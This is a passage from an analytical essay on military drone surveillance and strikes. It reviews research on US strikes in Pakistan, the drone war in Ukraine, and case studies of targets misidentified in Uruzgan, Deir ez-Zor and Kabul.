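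The researchers argue that strikes caused the drop in attacks because the timing of strikes was partly luck. Cloud, a shortage of drones or an official's schedule could delay a strike from one week to the next. They still urge caution, and they found no solid evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike. Attacks fell further when a strike killed a leader, but the change in casualties was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

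The model also may not separate the effect of strikes from the effect of surveillance, since drones were watching in many of the weeks without strikes too. If militants lay low when they heard more drones overhead, and more drones also led to more strikes, the model's estimate of the strikes' effect would include an effect of the surveillance.

Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the whole drone programme rather than single strikes. They estimated how violence changed in the area it covered, using details of American cooperation with Pakistan and data on attack locations. In the year before the programme, that area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The programme was associated with nine to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. Attacks fell by roughly half, about twice the drop Johnston and Sarbahi found in strike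 weeks.

Mir and Moore conclude that the damage from the strikes cannot explain all of this. They attribute much of it to fear of being hit, which made insurgents move, communicate and trust one another less. If so, fear would also have reduced violence in weeks without strikes, and comparing weeks with and without strikes would miss that part of the effect.

In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir adds evidence from interviews with surviving mid-level members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. They described desertions and a shortage of men, and said little to suggest that anger over civilian deaths had brought in many recruits. Leaders suspected newcomers of spying for the drone programme. People who survived and agreed to talk may not be typical, but their accounts fit the fall in violence.

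*Drones and civilians*, a review of research from several disciplines, goes further and attributes the fall in militant violence mainly to surveillance, which it defines to include phone monitoring and other intelligence work as well as drones. But the militants feared the drones because some drones fired missiles. They would hardly have stopped using their phones because of a camera nobody connected with an attack. The Pakistani evidence therefore supports surveillance backed by a credible threat, and it cannot show how much surveillance would have achieved without one. The French operations show that the threat did not have to come from the drone itself, but the United States had no jets or troops operating openly in the tribal areas.

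The same review describes drone surveillance as also terrorising the civilians who live under it. It finds that militants responded to the killing of their leaders by attacking civilians instead of soldiers.

Mir compares the American campaign in Pakistan with the less successful one in Yemen. He argues that strikes work when the United States knows the local population well and can act on leads quickly. In Pakistan it had many drones, nearby bases and covert help from Pakistani intelligence. In Yemen, until 2013, it did not maintain continuous aerial surveillance, the government was a weak partner, and the rules for strikes were strict. This suggests that strikes achieve less without sustained surveillance, but it is impossible to say how much each of these three differences mattered.

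### The evidence that strikes made things worse

Other researchers have found that strikes increased terrorism. In *Gone with the wind*, Mahmood and Jetter (2023) studied 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 using daily wind conditions. Wind can stop a drone strike, but militants have little reason to plan a bombing around it. If attacks rise after days when the wind favoured strikes, the strikes are the likely cause. They estimated that strikes caused up to 19 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan over the period, and that these attacks killed more than 3,000 people. A later *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"* reproduced all of the paper's results. That rules out errors in the calculation but does not test whether wind affects terrorism in some other way, such as by keeping surveillance drones on the ground.

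A working paper, *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, uses cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base in a similar way. It finds that strikes in North Waziristan, the district the drones hit most, led to a large short-run rise in suicide attacks across Pakistan.

The studies may disagree partly because they covered different areas. Johnston and Sarbahi found no sign that strikes pushed violence into surrounding areas, but they looked only up to 150 km away. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, argue that strikes led militants to move their operations to cities. Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, is far more than 150 km from the strikes.

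The studies also measure different effects. Mir and Moore estimate the effect of introducing a whole programme of surveillance and strikes, while Mahmood and Jetter estimate the effect of one additional strike. Both could be right if constant surveillance and the threat of attack held down violence in the tribal areas while individual strikes provoked revenge elsewhere. In that case, more strikes would not have reduced violence further. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than assuming that one side miscalculated.

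### How other countries use them

The American campaigns are not typical. In December 2018, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Armed Drones in the Middle East*, by Aniseh Bassiri Tabrizi and Justin Bronk. It examined seven countries in the region that had armed drones and found that only Iran, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had changed how they used air power as a result.

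Jordan and Saudi Arabia already had capable jets and bought armed drones largely for status. Iraq used them alongside crewed aircraft. Israel, which had the longest experience of the seven countries surveyed, also used them to strike individuals and weapons shipments, but still saw surveillance as the drones' main job. Owning armed drones therefore does little by itself for an air force that already has other ways to strike. The survey is eight years old. Saudi Arabia was then planning to produce up to 300 armed drones with Chinese help, so its position may have changed.

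In the three countries that did change, much of the difference was political. RUSI reports that all three carried out strikes abroad, including assassinations, that their leaders would probably have considered too risky with crewed aircraft. Iran also gained an ability it had lacked. Armed drones can therefore make a government more willing to attack without giving it any new information about the target.

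### The record in 2025 and 2026

Britain's recent experience comes close to showing what drones still contribute when an air force keeps using them for surveillance but stops using them for strikes. Its Reapers made their last operational flight in 2025, after 18 years and more than 173,000 flying hours, according to the RAF. That averages slightly more than one aircraft in the air at all times. Each British crew included a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator.

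British Reaper drones were still carrying out strikes in 2025, their final year of service. Drone Wars UK, an advocacy group that opposes the programme, says a crew in north-western Syria on 10 June had been watching a man they believed belonged to ISIS, followed him when he rode off on a motorcycle, and killed him with a Hellfire missile. Local reports said the blast injured someone else. UK Defence Journal's *British drone strike hits terrorists in Syria* describes another strike before the Reaper retired that September, in which a crew saw a known ISIS member get into a vehicle, followed it, judged that no civilians were at risk, and destroyed it.

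The British defence ministry stopped releasing its strike statistics in January 2023, so nobody outside the government can update the 2014 to 2018 figures for how often crews watched without firing.

The Reaper's replacement, the Protector, can stay in the air for more than 40 hours, but it entered service without clearance to carry weapons. Drone Wars UK tracked two of them to Cyprus in October 2025 and later towards Syria, where they took over the Reaper's surveillance. In March 2026, after a small drone hit the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus, Protectors reportedly patrolled off Lebanon to give warning of more, but they could not shoot any down. The ministry still described their surveillance over Iraq and Syria as valuable, though it has an interest in defending a programme costing £1.46 billion.

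Britain clearly does not consider surveillance alone enough. Greet (2026) reports in *Protector RG1 Completes UK Weapons Qualification Testing* that the drone finished tests with a guided bomb and the Brimstone missile on 18 June. But Singsit (2026), in *New RAF Protector drone tracks Russian warships*, describes the Protector using its sensors on its first operational flights in British airspace. In peacetime, tracking a warship is useful even though nobody intends to attack it.

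Arming a surveillance drone is most useful against an enemy that cannot shoot back at it. Holland Michel cites the manufacturer's claim that the Reaper's radar can detect targets up to 75 km away, while a Hellfire missile reaches only about 10 km. A crew that wants to fire must therefore fly the drone much closer than one that only needs to know where vehicles are moving. Getting that close was far more dangerous over Iran, where the United States lost many Reapers in 2026, than over Syria, where ISIS had few weapons that could reach them.

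## How much has drone surveillance changed fighting between armies?

Russia and Ukraine can both shoot down large aircraft, so neither air force flies freely over the front. Both armies still watch the ground from the air day and night, mostly with small drones they expect to lose. Their war is the best evidence of what drone surveillance does when both sides can fight back, but it mainly covers drones under human control. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that software sped up analysis and helped steer drones, while human operators kept control of lethal decisions.

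### From artillery spotting to a shared map

Drones first mattered in the war in Ukraine as spotters for artillery. On 11 July 2014, before the full-scale invasion, rockets hit Ukrainian troops parked near the village of Zelenopillia in eastern Ukraine and killed about three dozen of them. Accounts describe drones overhead shortly before the rockets landed.

A gun crew usually can't see its target. If the first shell lands 200 metres beyond a parked truck, an observer reports the miss, the crew shortens the range, and they repeat this until a shell hits. An observer on the ground needs a clear view of the truck and may be close enough for the enemy to shoot at. A drone crew can do the same job from behind a hill, and the view from above makes it much easier to judge how far a shell fell short or long. The gun crew then needs fewer corrections, which gives the truck less time to drive away.

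Ukrainian volunteers wrote software to share such sightings. Kropyva runs on a tablet and helps gun crews plot targets and calculate their fire. Delta is a shared map of the battlefield that combines information from drones, satellites, listening devices, intercepted signals and individual soldiers. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026), who was Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, traces Delta to work that began in 2014. Use of Delta grew quickly after the invasion of 2022 because units had broadband even in remote parts of the front.

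### Four layers of cameras

| Layer | Example | Reach | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Commercial imaging satellites | The whole front and far behind it | Camps, bridges, new trenches |
| Long-range drones | Russia's Orlan-10 | About 120 km behind the front, for about 10 hours | Air defences, convoys, reserves |
| Small quadcopters | The Chinese-made Mavic | A few kilometres, for well under an hour | Individual soldiers and trenches |
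| Attack drones with cameras | First-person-view (FPV) drones | Usually 5 to 15 km | A close view of the target until impact |

The pilot of an FPV drone watches video from a camera in its nose and flies it into the target. Most FPV drones are controlled by radio, but some are controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind them, so jamming can't affect them. The Orlan and FPV ranges come from the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). The Institute reported that the reach of Russia's fibre-optic drones grew from about 7 km in early spring 2025 to about 20 km that summer. The Molniya, a winged Russian type, had an average reach of up to 50 km.

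Besides drone cameras, commanders use electronic intelligence, which detects the enemy's radio and radar signals and helps them decide what a drone should look at. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, calls it the most reliable passive way to track enemy positions, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian units and time in their command posts.

### One sighting, from detection to strike

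Suppose the three trucks under the trees are 12 km from a Ukrainian drone team. An intercepted radio signal suggests something is there. The crew of a long-range drone turns its camera towards the tree line, recognises the rocket launcher and marks it on the shared map. An officer checks that no friendly troops are nearby, looks for civilians, and gives the target to whichever unit can hit it soonest. Another drone watches the strike so the officer knows whether to order a second strike.

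If marking the launcher takes one minute and approving the attack takes two, an FPV drone flying at 90 km/h arrives after 11 minutes. The crew expected the launcher to fire within ten minutes and drive away, so the drone may be too late. A howitzer shell would land after about six minutes, including two for the gun crew to get ready and one in the air. But an FPV pilot can follow the launcher down the road, which an ordinary shell can't do. Keeping an FPV drone waiting near the road would shorten the delay further but drain its battery.

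These times are illustrative. Zagorodnyuk writes that the real interval between detecting and striking a target has fallen to minutes and sometimes seconds. He gives no measurements, and the figure can only describe sightings that led to a strike, not those where, for example, no weapon was free.

Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that sorting information and acting on it faster than the enemy mattered more than visibility alone. A brigade with a hundred marks on its map still has to work out which one is the launcher about to fire.

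### How good are the numbers?

Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the strip where drones quickly attack anything that moves. According to Ukrainian accounts collected by the Institute for the Study of War, it extended 500 metres to 2 km from the front in 2024, and at least 10 km by the summer of 2025. In October 2026, *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) put it at about 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) wide on both sides of the front. *Военный аналитик назвал особенности украинской килл-зоны на фронте* (DonPress, 2026) cites the French analyst Clément Molin, who describes a Ukrainian zone that extends up to 30 km into Russian-held territory, with longer-range drones striking beyond it.

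The zone has grown, but these figures don't all measure the same thing. The 2025 estimate relies mostly on accounts from soldiers in a few sectors. One said vehicles within 5 km of the front were as "good as finished", while those at 10 km were in danger. Watling also describes a belt of about 30 km in which Ukraine can systematically attack Russian forces. But in the Ukrainian military statistics he reviewed for 2025, most FPV kills happened within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side. A truck driver 25 km behind the front is within drone range but much less likely to encounter a drone than a driver near the front.

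Estimates of drone damage also measure different things. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which covers 2024, is the source of a widely used estimate that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. The Australian Army Research Centre repeats that estimate and adds that drones caused about 80 percent of casualties and supplied 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. In April 2026 Zagorodnyuk credited drone units with over 80 percent of Russian casualties. By September, Mykhailo Fedorov, another former defence minister, was saying that drones made 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

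Drones' shares of equipment losses, casualties and strikes can't be combined into one trend because they count different things. If crews send five drones after one truck, they may record five strikes and one destroyed vehicle. Drones' share of strikes could therefore rise from 80 to 95 percent while their share of casualties stayed the same.

The Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform, reported 302,000 Russian casualties from drones by late October, or about 1,000 a day, in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's separate drone branch, says the true number is higher because his pilots count only losses verified in Delta. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* that the branch counted 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded in the first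 five days of October.

Checking claims against video is much better than accepting a pilot's word, but it still favors drones because their strikes are more likely to be filmed. An attack drone films its own approach and a second drone often films the result, while there may be no camera on a soldier who steps on a mine. Video can also make a damaged gun look destroyed. Watling reports that Ukrainian analysts put the number of Russian guns destroyed by drones at about half the public claims, because many hits only damaged guns, which the Russians then repaired.

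Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, cited data from a medical facility near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he said 70 percent of injuries to soldiers and civilians came from FPV drone attacks along roads. The data come from a single unnamed facility and leave out people who died before they reached it. They still fit with the military's figures in showing that drones now cause most of the casualties on this front, although nobody can say with confidence whether the share is 70 or 90 percent.

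### How soldiers move now

Ukrainian surveillance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Some of that fall may reflect better hiding, since the Ukrainians could count only the tanks they saw. Russia had also lost many tanks. But crews on both sides describe the same change. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian tank commander who keeps his T-72 hidden under webbing and says tanks won't enter an open field.

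Artillery has spread out too. Watling found that guns now work singly instead of in batteries, usually dug into tree lines behind mesh screens. Crews check for drones overhead before firing, rarely fire more than ten rounds at a time, and keep their ammunition away from the gun.

Russian infantry now often attack in groups of two to five. Soldiers hold sheets of heat-blocking material away from their bodies to hide from infrared cameras. A command post follows them with its own drone and directs them by radio, so surveillance helps these soldiers attack as well as forcing them to hide. Once enough of them have gathered near a Ukrainian position, they can cut off its supplies or draw Ukrainian drones into searching for them, which exposes the drone crews.

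Moving supplies has become as dangerous as attacking. A Ukrainian soldier near Dobropillia said men walked up to 14 km to carry supplies to the front because using a car was close to suicidal. Troops also stay in their positions for much longer, since leaving may be more dangerous than spending another week underground. Both armies use drones and ground robots to carry food and ammunition. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that drones are "doing all logistics too". Kostiuk and colleagues are more cautious about the ground robots, which they still call experimental. The robots can lose their connection, and enemy drones can see them on the last stretch of the route.

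The overall result has been slow movement and very heavy casualties. Re: Russia, a research platform, estimates that Russia gained no more than 4,000 to 5,000 square km in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, for more than 400,000 killed and wounded. It attributes the stalemate to drones, which make it almost impossible to gather a large force undetected. Watling adds that Russia trains its infantry badly and often fails to support them when they break through, while Ukraine has too few soldiers to hold a continuous line. With more infantry, Ukraine might have fewer gaps for groups of three men to walk through.

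### Is surprise nearly over?

Zagorodnyuk thinks the front now has "near-perfect visibility". In his account, drones detect and attack a large formation before it finishes assembling, so armies have to advance in small groups. He thinks this favours the defender, at least for now. If he is right, commanders can no longer rely on the usual method of attack, which is to gather tanks, infantry and guns secretly in one place and break through before the enemy can respond.

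Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue against the idea of a drone revolution. Their *International Security* article, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, describes air warfare as a contest in which each side tries to detect the other while avoiding detection. Since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have made exposure extremely dangerous, and they argue that drones face the same danger as other aircraft. An air force still needs jamming, decoys, intelligence and skilled crews to get drones past enemy defences.

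They tested this against three claims they attributed to people who believe drones have revolutionised war: that drones should favour the attacker by getting past air defences, help weaker armies catch up with stronger ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They examined wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where people had credited drones with transforming the fighting. Turkey's TB2 drone was prominent in all three.

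In Libya, Turkey gave the government in Tripoli 12 TB2 drones between May and July 2019. Its enemy, Khalifa Haftar's army, had Russian-made air defences and destroyed nearly all of them within a few months. The balance changed after November, when Turkey sent air defence missiles and a powerful jamming system that blinded Haftar's radars. The Tripoli government could then resume its drone strikes. In May 2020, Haftar's air defence crews switched off their radars and began using cameras to find targets, which let them shoot down several more drones, but by then his army had lost too much ground.

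Turkey did better in Idlib, in north-western Syria, in early 2020. Its forces found Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed air defence radars, and used drones to strike targets and pass coordinates to artillery. Syrian troops overcame much of their disadvantage by sending orders on paper instead of using phones. Within a few days, their short-range air defences also shot down ten Turkish drones.

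Nagorno-Karabakh is the hardest case for sceptics who doubt that drones have changed fighting between armies. In the 44-day war of 2020, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about 60 Armenian air defence systems in the early fighting, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. Calcara and colleagues attribute these losses only partly to the drones. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control as decoys. When Armenian crews turned on their radars to track the decoys, they revealed their own positions, which Azerbaijan then attacked. Many of the Armenian systems were decades old, and Armenian troops moved in large groups in the open by day.

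The most important battle of the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war took place without drone support. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the town of Shusha. Fog then kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour, so the soldiers fought street by street with rockets and anti-tank missiles.

The cases support the claim that large drones need help against a capable enemy, and the Reaper losses over Iran are consistent with it. But it is easy to attribute a success to skill once the winner is known. The argument is most convincing where one specific thing changed and the results soon followed, as with the jamming system in Libya.

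The study by Calcara and colleagues is also limited by its focus on large drones, most weighing more than 600 kg. A follow-up by Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues (2023), *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare*, also concerned types such as the Reaper and TB2. Zagorodnyuk answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that the airspace now has layers. An army can drive away aircraft and large drones and still have hundreds of small ones flying below the reach of its missiles, each much cheaper than the missile needed to hit it. The article *The drone revolution?* criticises the debate for splitting into believers and sceptics with little room in between. A middle position seems right here, because the sceptics' evidence about TB2s can't show what thousands of quadcopters do.

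### Hiding under thousands of small drones

Ukraine achieved a major surprise at least once despite widespread surveillance, when its troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (Boyer and Becker, 2024) reports that Ukrainian forces held 490 square miles (about 1,270 square km) after 18 days. The attack came before the kill zone reached its present depth, and on a quieter part of the border, so it doesn't prove that an army could do the same near Pokrovsk today.

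Small groups of soldiers can still hide from drones. War on the Rocks describes two positions a few hundred metres apart. Enemy forces destroyed one after it exposed itself to drones. The men in the other had covered holes, ponchos that hid their body heat, and suppressors on their weapons, and their position survived for ten days.

Bad weather also limits surveillance, because FPV drones can't operate in it and strong wind shortens the flights of larger drones. Watling found that armies can open local gaps in surveillance by combining bad weather with attacks on drones and their crews. Russian troops wait for such gaps before advancing on motorcycles and buggies. Infrared cameras also work less well at times, usually around dawn and dusk, when soldiers and vehicles stand out less against the ground.

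Some Ukrainian units have developed a method of attack that exploits these gaps. They first shoot down the enemy's surveillance drones over the area they plan to take, while using their own to find the guns, drone crews and supply routes that support its defenders. They cut those routes with mines and FPV drones, then strike the enemy's positions. The assault troops, supported by jamming and artillery, advance only when conditions are favourable. The operation usually takes five to ten days.

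Two Ukrainian commanders who helped develop this method told Watling that successful attacks using it lost about 5 percent of the force in good terrain and 10 percent in bad terrain, while failed assaults without it lost up to 50 percent. The commanders may be biased, and comparing successes with failures makes any method look better than it is. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that surveillance has made every attack hopeless. The attackers first blind the defenders over one small area, which takes days and warns them that an attack is coming.

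Losing the communications network can matter as much as losing the drones' cameras. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes how Ukrainian troops pushed back a Russian army in the south-east during the three weeks after its communications collapsed.

Drone crews also adapt quickly. Trees in the Serebryanske Forest used to protect Ukrainian trucks by interfering with radio-controlled drones. In 2025 Russian crews began flying drones controlled through fibre-optic cables along the forest roads. Some cables snagged, but enough drones got through to disrupt Ukrainian supplies. Russian crews also land drones beside roads and leave them switched off, sometimes for weeks, until a vehicle comes past.

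The evidence therefore suggests that drone surveillance falls short of near-perfect visibility. An army that gathers a large force within reach of small drones can expect the enemy to notice, unless it has first countered those drones. But two men under a heat-blocking sheet have a reasonable chance of getting through undetected, and on a foggy morning a larger group may too.

### The camera or the cheap weapon?

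According to Watling, the most transformative element of the war is the ability to keep the battlefield under observation at every level of command. The strongest reason to agree is that attack drones are poor at finding their own targets. Suppose an FPV drone has enough battery to search for ten minutes at 60 km/h, and its pilot can scan a strip 200 metres wide. It would cover 2 square km. In a random search of a 40-square-km area, it would have about a 5 percent chance of finding one hidden truck, by Koopman's formula. If a quadcopter crew has already found the truck, the pilot can spend those ten minutes chasing it.

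Surveillance alone can't explain why the kill zone grew so much in 2025. Russia already had the Orlan-10 in 2014, and in 2023 both armies could see well behind the front. Attack drones changed most between 2024 and 2025. There were many more of them, they flew further, and fibre-optic cables protected many of them from jamming. Surveillance drones also improved, and an FPV drone carries its own camera, so the two causes are hard to separate completely. Still, the timing suggests that the zone's recent growth came more from changes in attack drones than from better surveillance.

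Cheap weapons also made smaller targets worth attacking. A gun crew that fires at two men carrying water reveals its position for little gain, but an FPV drone is cheap enough to use against them. Surveillance had already made it dangerous to gather a battalion, and now that cheap weapons are plentiful, even walking to a trench is dangerous.

Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025. If Russia suffered 400,000 casualties that year and drones caused 80 percent of them, Ukraine used roughly 12 drones for each casualty they caused. This ratio is very rough because many drones attacked vehicles or only carried cameras, and others failed or were jammed. But it shows how much the effect of drones depends on having enough of them for repeated attempts.

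Having many drones can also keep information accurate for longer. Just before an assault, Ukrainian units send up FPV drones that may have no particular target, because defenders who can hear them tend to stay where they are. The map of defenders' positions that the attackers built over the previous days is then still accurate when the infantry arrives.

In August 2025, Watling found that Ukrainian drone crews could "see far more targets than they can hit", so another surveillance drone would have helped them little. Senior officers in the drone regiments told him they wanted a wider mix of weapons, because they were using FPV drones for jobs that other weapons would have done better.

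## Why are targets misidentified after hours of watching?

Most of the people a Ukrainian drone crew sees near the front are soldiers. American crews over Afghanistan and Syria were often looking for a few fighters who dressed like everyone around them, and they tried to compensate by watching longer. Even so, four strikes between 2010 and 2021 killed the wrong people. Drones supplied pictures for all four, and people made every decision.

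### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a dozen American special operations soldiers were near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, central Afghanistan. A few miles away, the crew of an AC-130 attack plane saw a pickup and an SUV meet on a road. The drivers flashed their headlights at 5:08, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times reconstruction. Six minutes later, the soldiers radioed that their commander intended to destroy the vehicles, although he still had to establish that the people in them were armed and a threat.

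The vehicles, which soon numbered three, carried more than 30 civilians, including shopkeepers, students and families who had agreed to travel together. A Predator crew in Nevada tracked them for three and a half hours. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed descriptions of what they saw. The commander could not see the vehicles, so he depended on what the Predator's pilot told him by radio.

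The crew interpreted almost everything to fit their first suspicion. When the travellers stopped to pray, the camera operator took it as proof that they were Taliban. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the military's investigation file, describes how the crew noticed a cold spot on each man's chest in the infrared picture. The pilot thought the men were hiding weapons under their clothes, so even the absence of a visible rifle counted as evidence that they were fighters. When the screeners reported a child, the pilot complained that they had not said "possible" child, and he told the soldiers about two "possible children". When the convoy later turned away from Khod, the crew supposed it was circling round to attack from the side.

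Reports also grew more alarming as people passed them on. At 5:34 the screeners reported one possible weapon, on a man in the pickup. Two minutes later an officer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar logged 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. The commander asked for more aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews who took off believed the soldiers were already fighting.

American eavesdroppers had heard talk of a Taliban unit gathering to attack, and the drone crew took this as confirmation that the travellers were insurgents. None of them was, so the talk, even if genuine, must have been about somebody else.

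Shortly before 9 a.m. the commander approved the attack, and helicopters fired on the convoy. They killed up to 23 people and wounded 12 before their crews noticed brightly coloured clothing that suggested women and children, and stopped firing. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated, found that the Predator crew had ignored or played down any information that the convoy was not an attacking force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), he credited the commander with waiting several hours but concluded that "the time bought by that patience was wasted". The commander did not clearly know which way the vehicles were going, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

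### From one army to another at Roboski

In December 2011 an unarmed American Predator drone flying over the border between Turkey and Iraq filmed a group crossing a mountain pass. Analysts thought they might be Kurdish fighters. Holland Michel recounts that the US military passed the targeting information to Turkey under a 2007 agreement, and that Turkish aircraft then killed 34 civilians. They were villagers from around Roboski, many of them teenagers, who smuggled fuel and cigarettes. Turkish military prosecutors closed the case in 2014 without a trial and called the strike an unavoidable error.

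Much less is publicly known about Roboski than about the other three strikes, including how long the Americans watched. Kurdish fighters used the same mountains, and a line of people and pack animals at night looks much the same from above whether they are carrying fuel or ammunition. The American analysts had only a suspicion, and it is unclear how much of their doubt reached the Turkish officers who ordered the strike. The United States had no direct control over what those officers did.

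### A friendly welcome at a Syrian camp

On 15 September 2016, drones over eastern Syria began following a vehicle that analysts had labelled as belonging to ISIS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. The vehicle drove to a camp near the city of Deir ez-Zor, where the men treated its occupants "with deference". Analysts concluded that the whole camp belonged to ISIS. On 17 September, American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft attacked it.

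The men in the camp were probably Syrian government forces, whom the coalition was not fighting. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that investigators could not visit the site and confirmed only 15 deaths from aerial imagery, while the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights reported 84.

Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the investigation, blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) also lists "improper labeling" and explains that the early ISIS label influenced the later analysis. For example, the friendly welcome suggested that the camp belonged to ISIS if the vehicle did, but suggested the opposite if the vehicle belonged to the Syrian army. Two days of video could add many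 such observations without testing the label they depended on.

One analyst did question the identification. He saw a tank in the video and typed into a chat room, "What we're looking at can't possibly be ISIL", using another name for ISIS. Air Force Times (2016) reports that his warning did not reach the people making the final decision. It might not have changed their minds, because others in the command centre had recently seen ISIS seize a Syrian army tank nearby. But nobody there had the job of arguing against the identification, as a "red team" would.

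Porter's *US strikes on Syrian troops* gives further details from the redacted summary of the investigation. Half an hour before the strike was due, somebody called the command centre to report a possible flag in one of the target areas, but nobody acknowledged the call. The centre also had a map that contradicted the one officers were using to show who held the ground. The investigators criticised officers for discussing what they could see from the air while neglecting what the military already knew about the area.

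Porter argues that these irregularities are consistent with a deliberate attack on Syrian troops. The investigators found no evidence of misconduct, and crews in Uruzgan had dismissed warnings in much the same way with no such motive. A coalition officer had also phoned the Russian military, Syria's ally, before the strike, but gave the wrong location. Coe accepted that the Russians would have objected if they had known the right one. When the Russians did call to stop the attack, they waited 27 minutes for their usual contact, and 15 of the 37 strikes took place during that time.

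### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport during the evacuation. American officers then received more than 60 reports of further attacks within 36 hours. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, gave a timeline of what followed on 29 August (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Up to six Reapers were watching a compound linked to ISIS-K, the group's Afghan branch, when a white Corolla pulled in at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed the car for eight hours. Men collected a bag, visited offices, unloaded jugs, and later loaded the boot with items that the strike team took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the driver backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, and a Hellfire missile hit the car two minutes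 later.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the American aid group Nutrition and Education International and had stopped at its office that day. The missile killed three men and seven children. The car and its contents had posed no risk to American forces, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

McKenzie said that the strike had not been rushed, and also that his forces had lacked the time to establish a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because following a car for eight hours shows only where it went that day. Knowing that the driver takes a similar route every working day might have made the stops look ordinary.

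The intelligence about the compound seems to have been good, since militants fired rockets from there less than a day later. According to Janes, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, said the failure came in linking the reports to a particular house and car. The crews chose Ahmadi's car because it stopped at the compound, then kept it in view all day without mistakenly switching to another Corolla.

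The team also misjudged who was near the car. It waited for the car to stop to reduce the danger to bystanders, but the car stopped in the courtyard of a family home. The team reported two adults there, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said found that a careful study of the video from two minutes before the launch shows evidence of a child. After the strike, the fireball was larger than a Hellfire should have produced, which seemed to confirm that the car had held explosives. Investigators later judged that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

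### Would more watchers have helped?

Drone video has no sound and doesn't provide the local knowledge a neighbour would have. Senior officers say drones have vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, but the newspaper adds that video can also prompt commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing. Local advice does not always prevent mistakes. In Uruzgan, Afghan troops working with the Americans said that nobody drove down from that area at night with their lights on, and that the vehicles must be bringing reinforcements.

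Handing a target from one aircraft to another can also cause errors. When the AC-130 over Uruzgan ran low on fuel and left at 5:34, only the Predator, with its narrow view, remained to watch dozens of people. Its crew kept track of the vehicles but also inherited the AC-130 crew's suspicions. Losing track of a target could make misidentification more common, but it did not cause the mistakes in Uruzgan, Deir ez-Zor or Kabul.

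A shortage of analysts is a problem for an air force with many drones. The US Air Force's 56 round-the-clock orbits would produce 1,344 hours of video a day if each sent down a single picture. Assigning one person to each picture would fill 168 eight-hour shifts a day, and one person is rarely enough. But the Florida unit watching the Uruzgan convoy doubled every position on its team with little effect, because the extra screeners watched the same narrow picture and the same pilot relayed what they said.

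The overload that mattered that night was at the headquarters in Kandahar, where the officer on duty usually monitored eight to ten operations at once. He had been in the post for three weeks, and his log has no entries for two hours while the commander was forming his judgement. Three officers senior to him were asleep, and he did not wake them.

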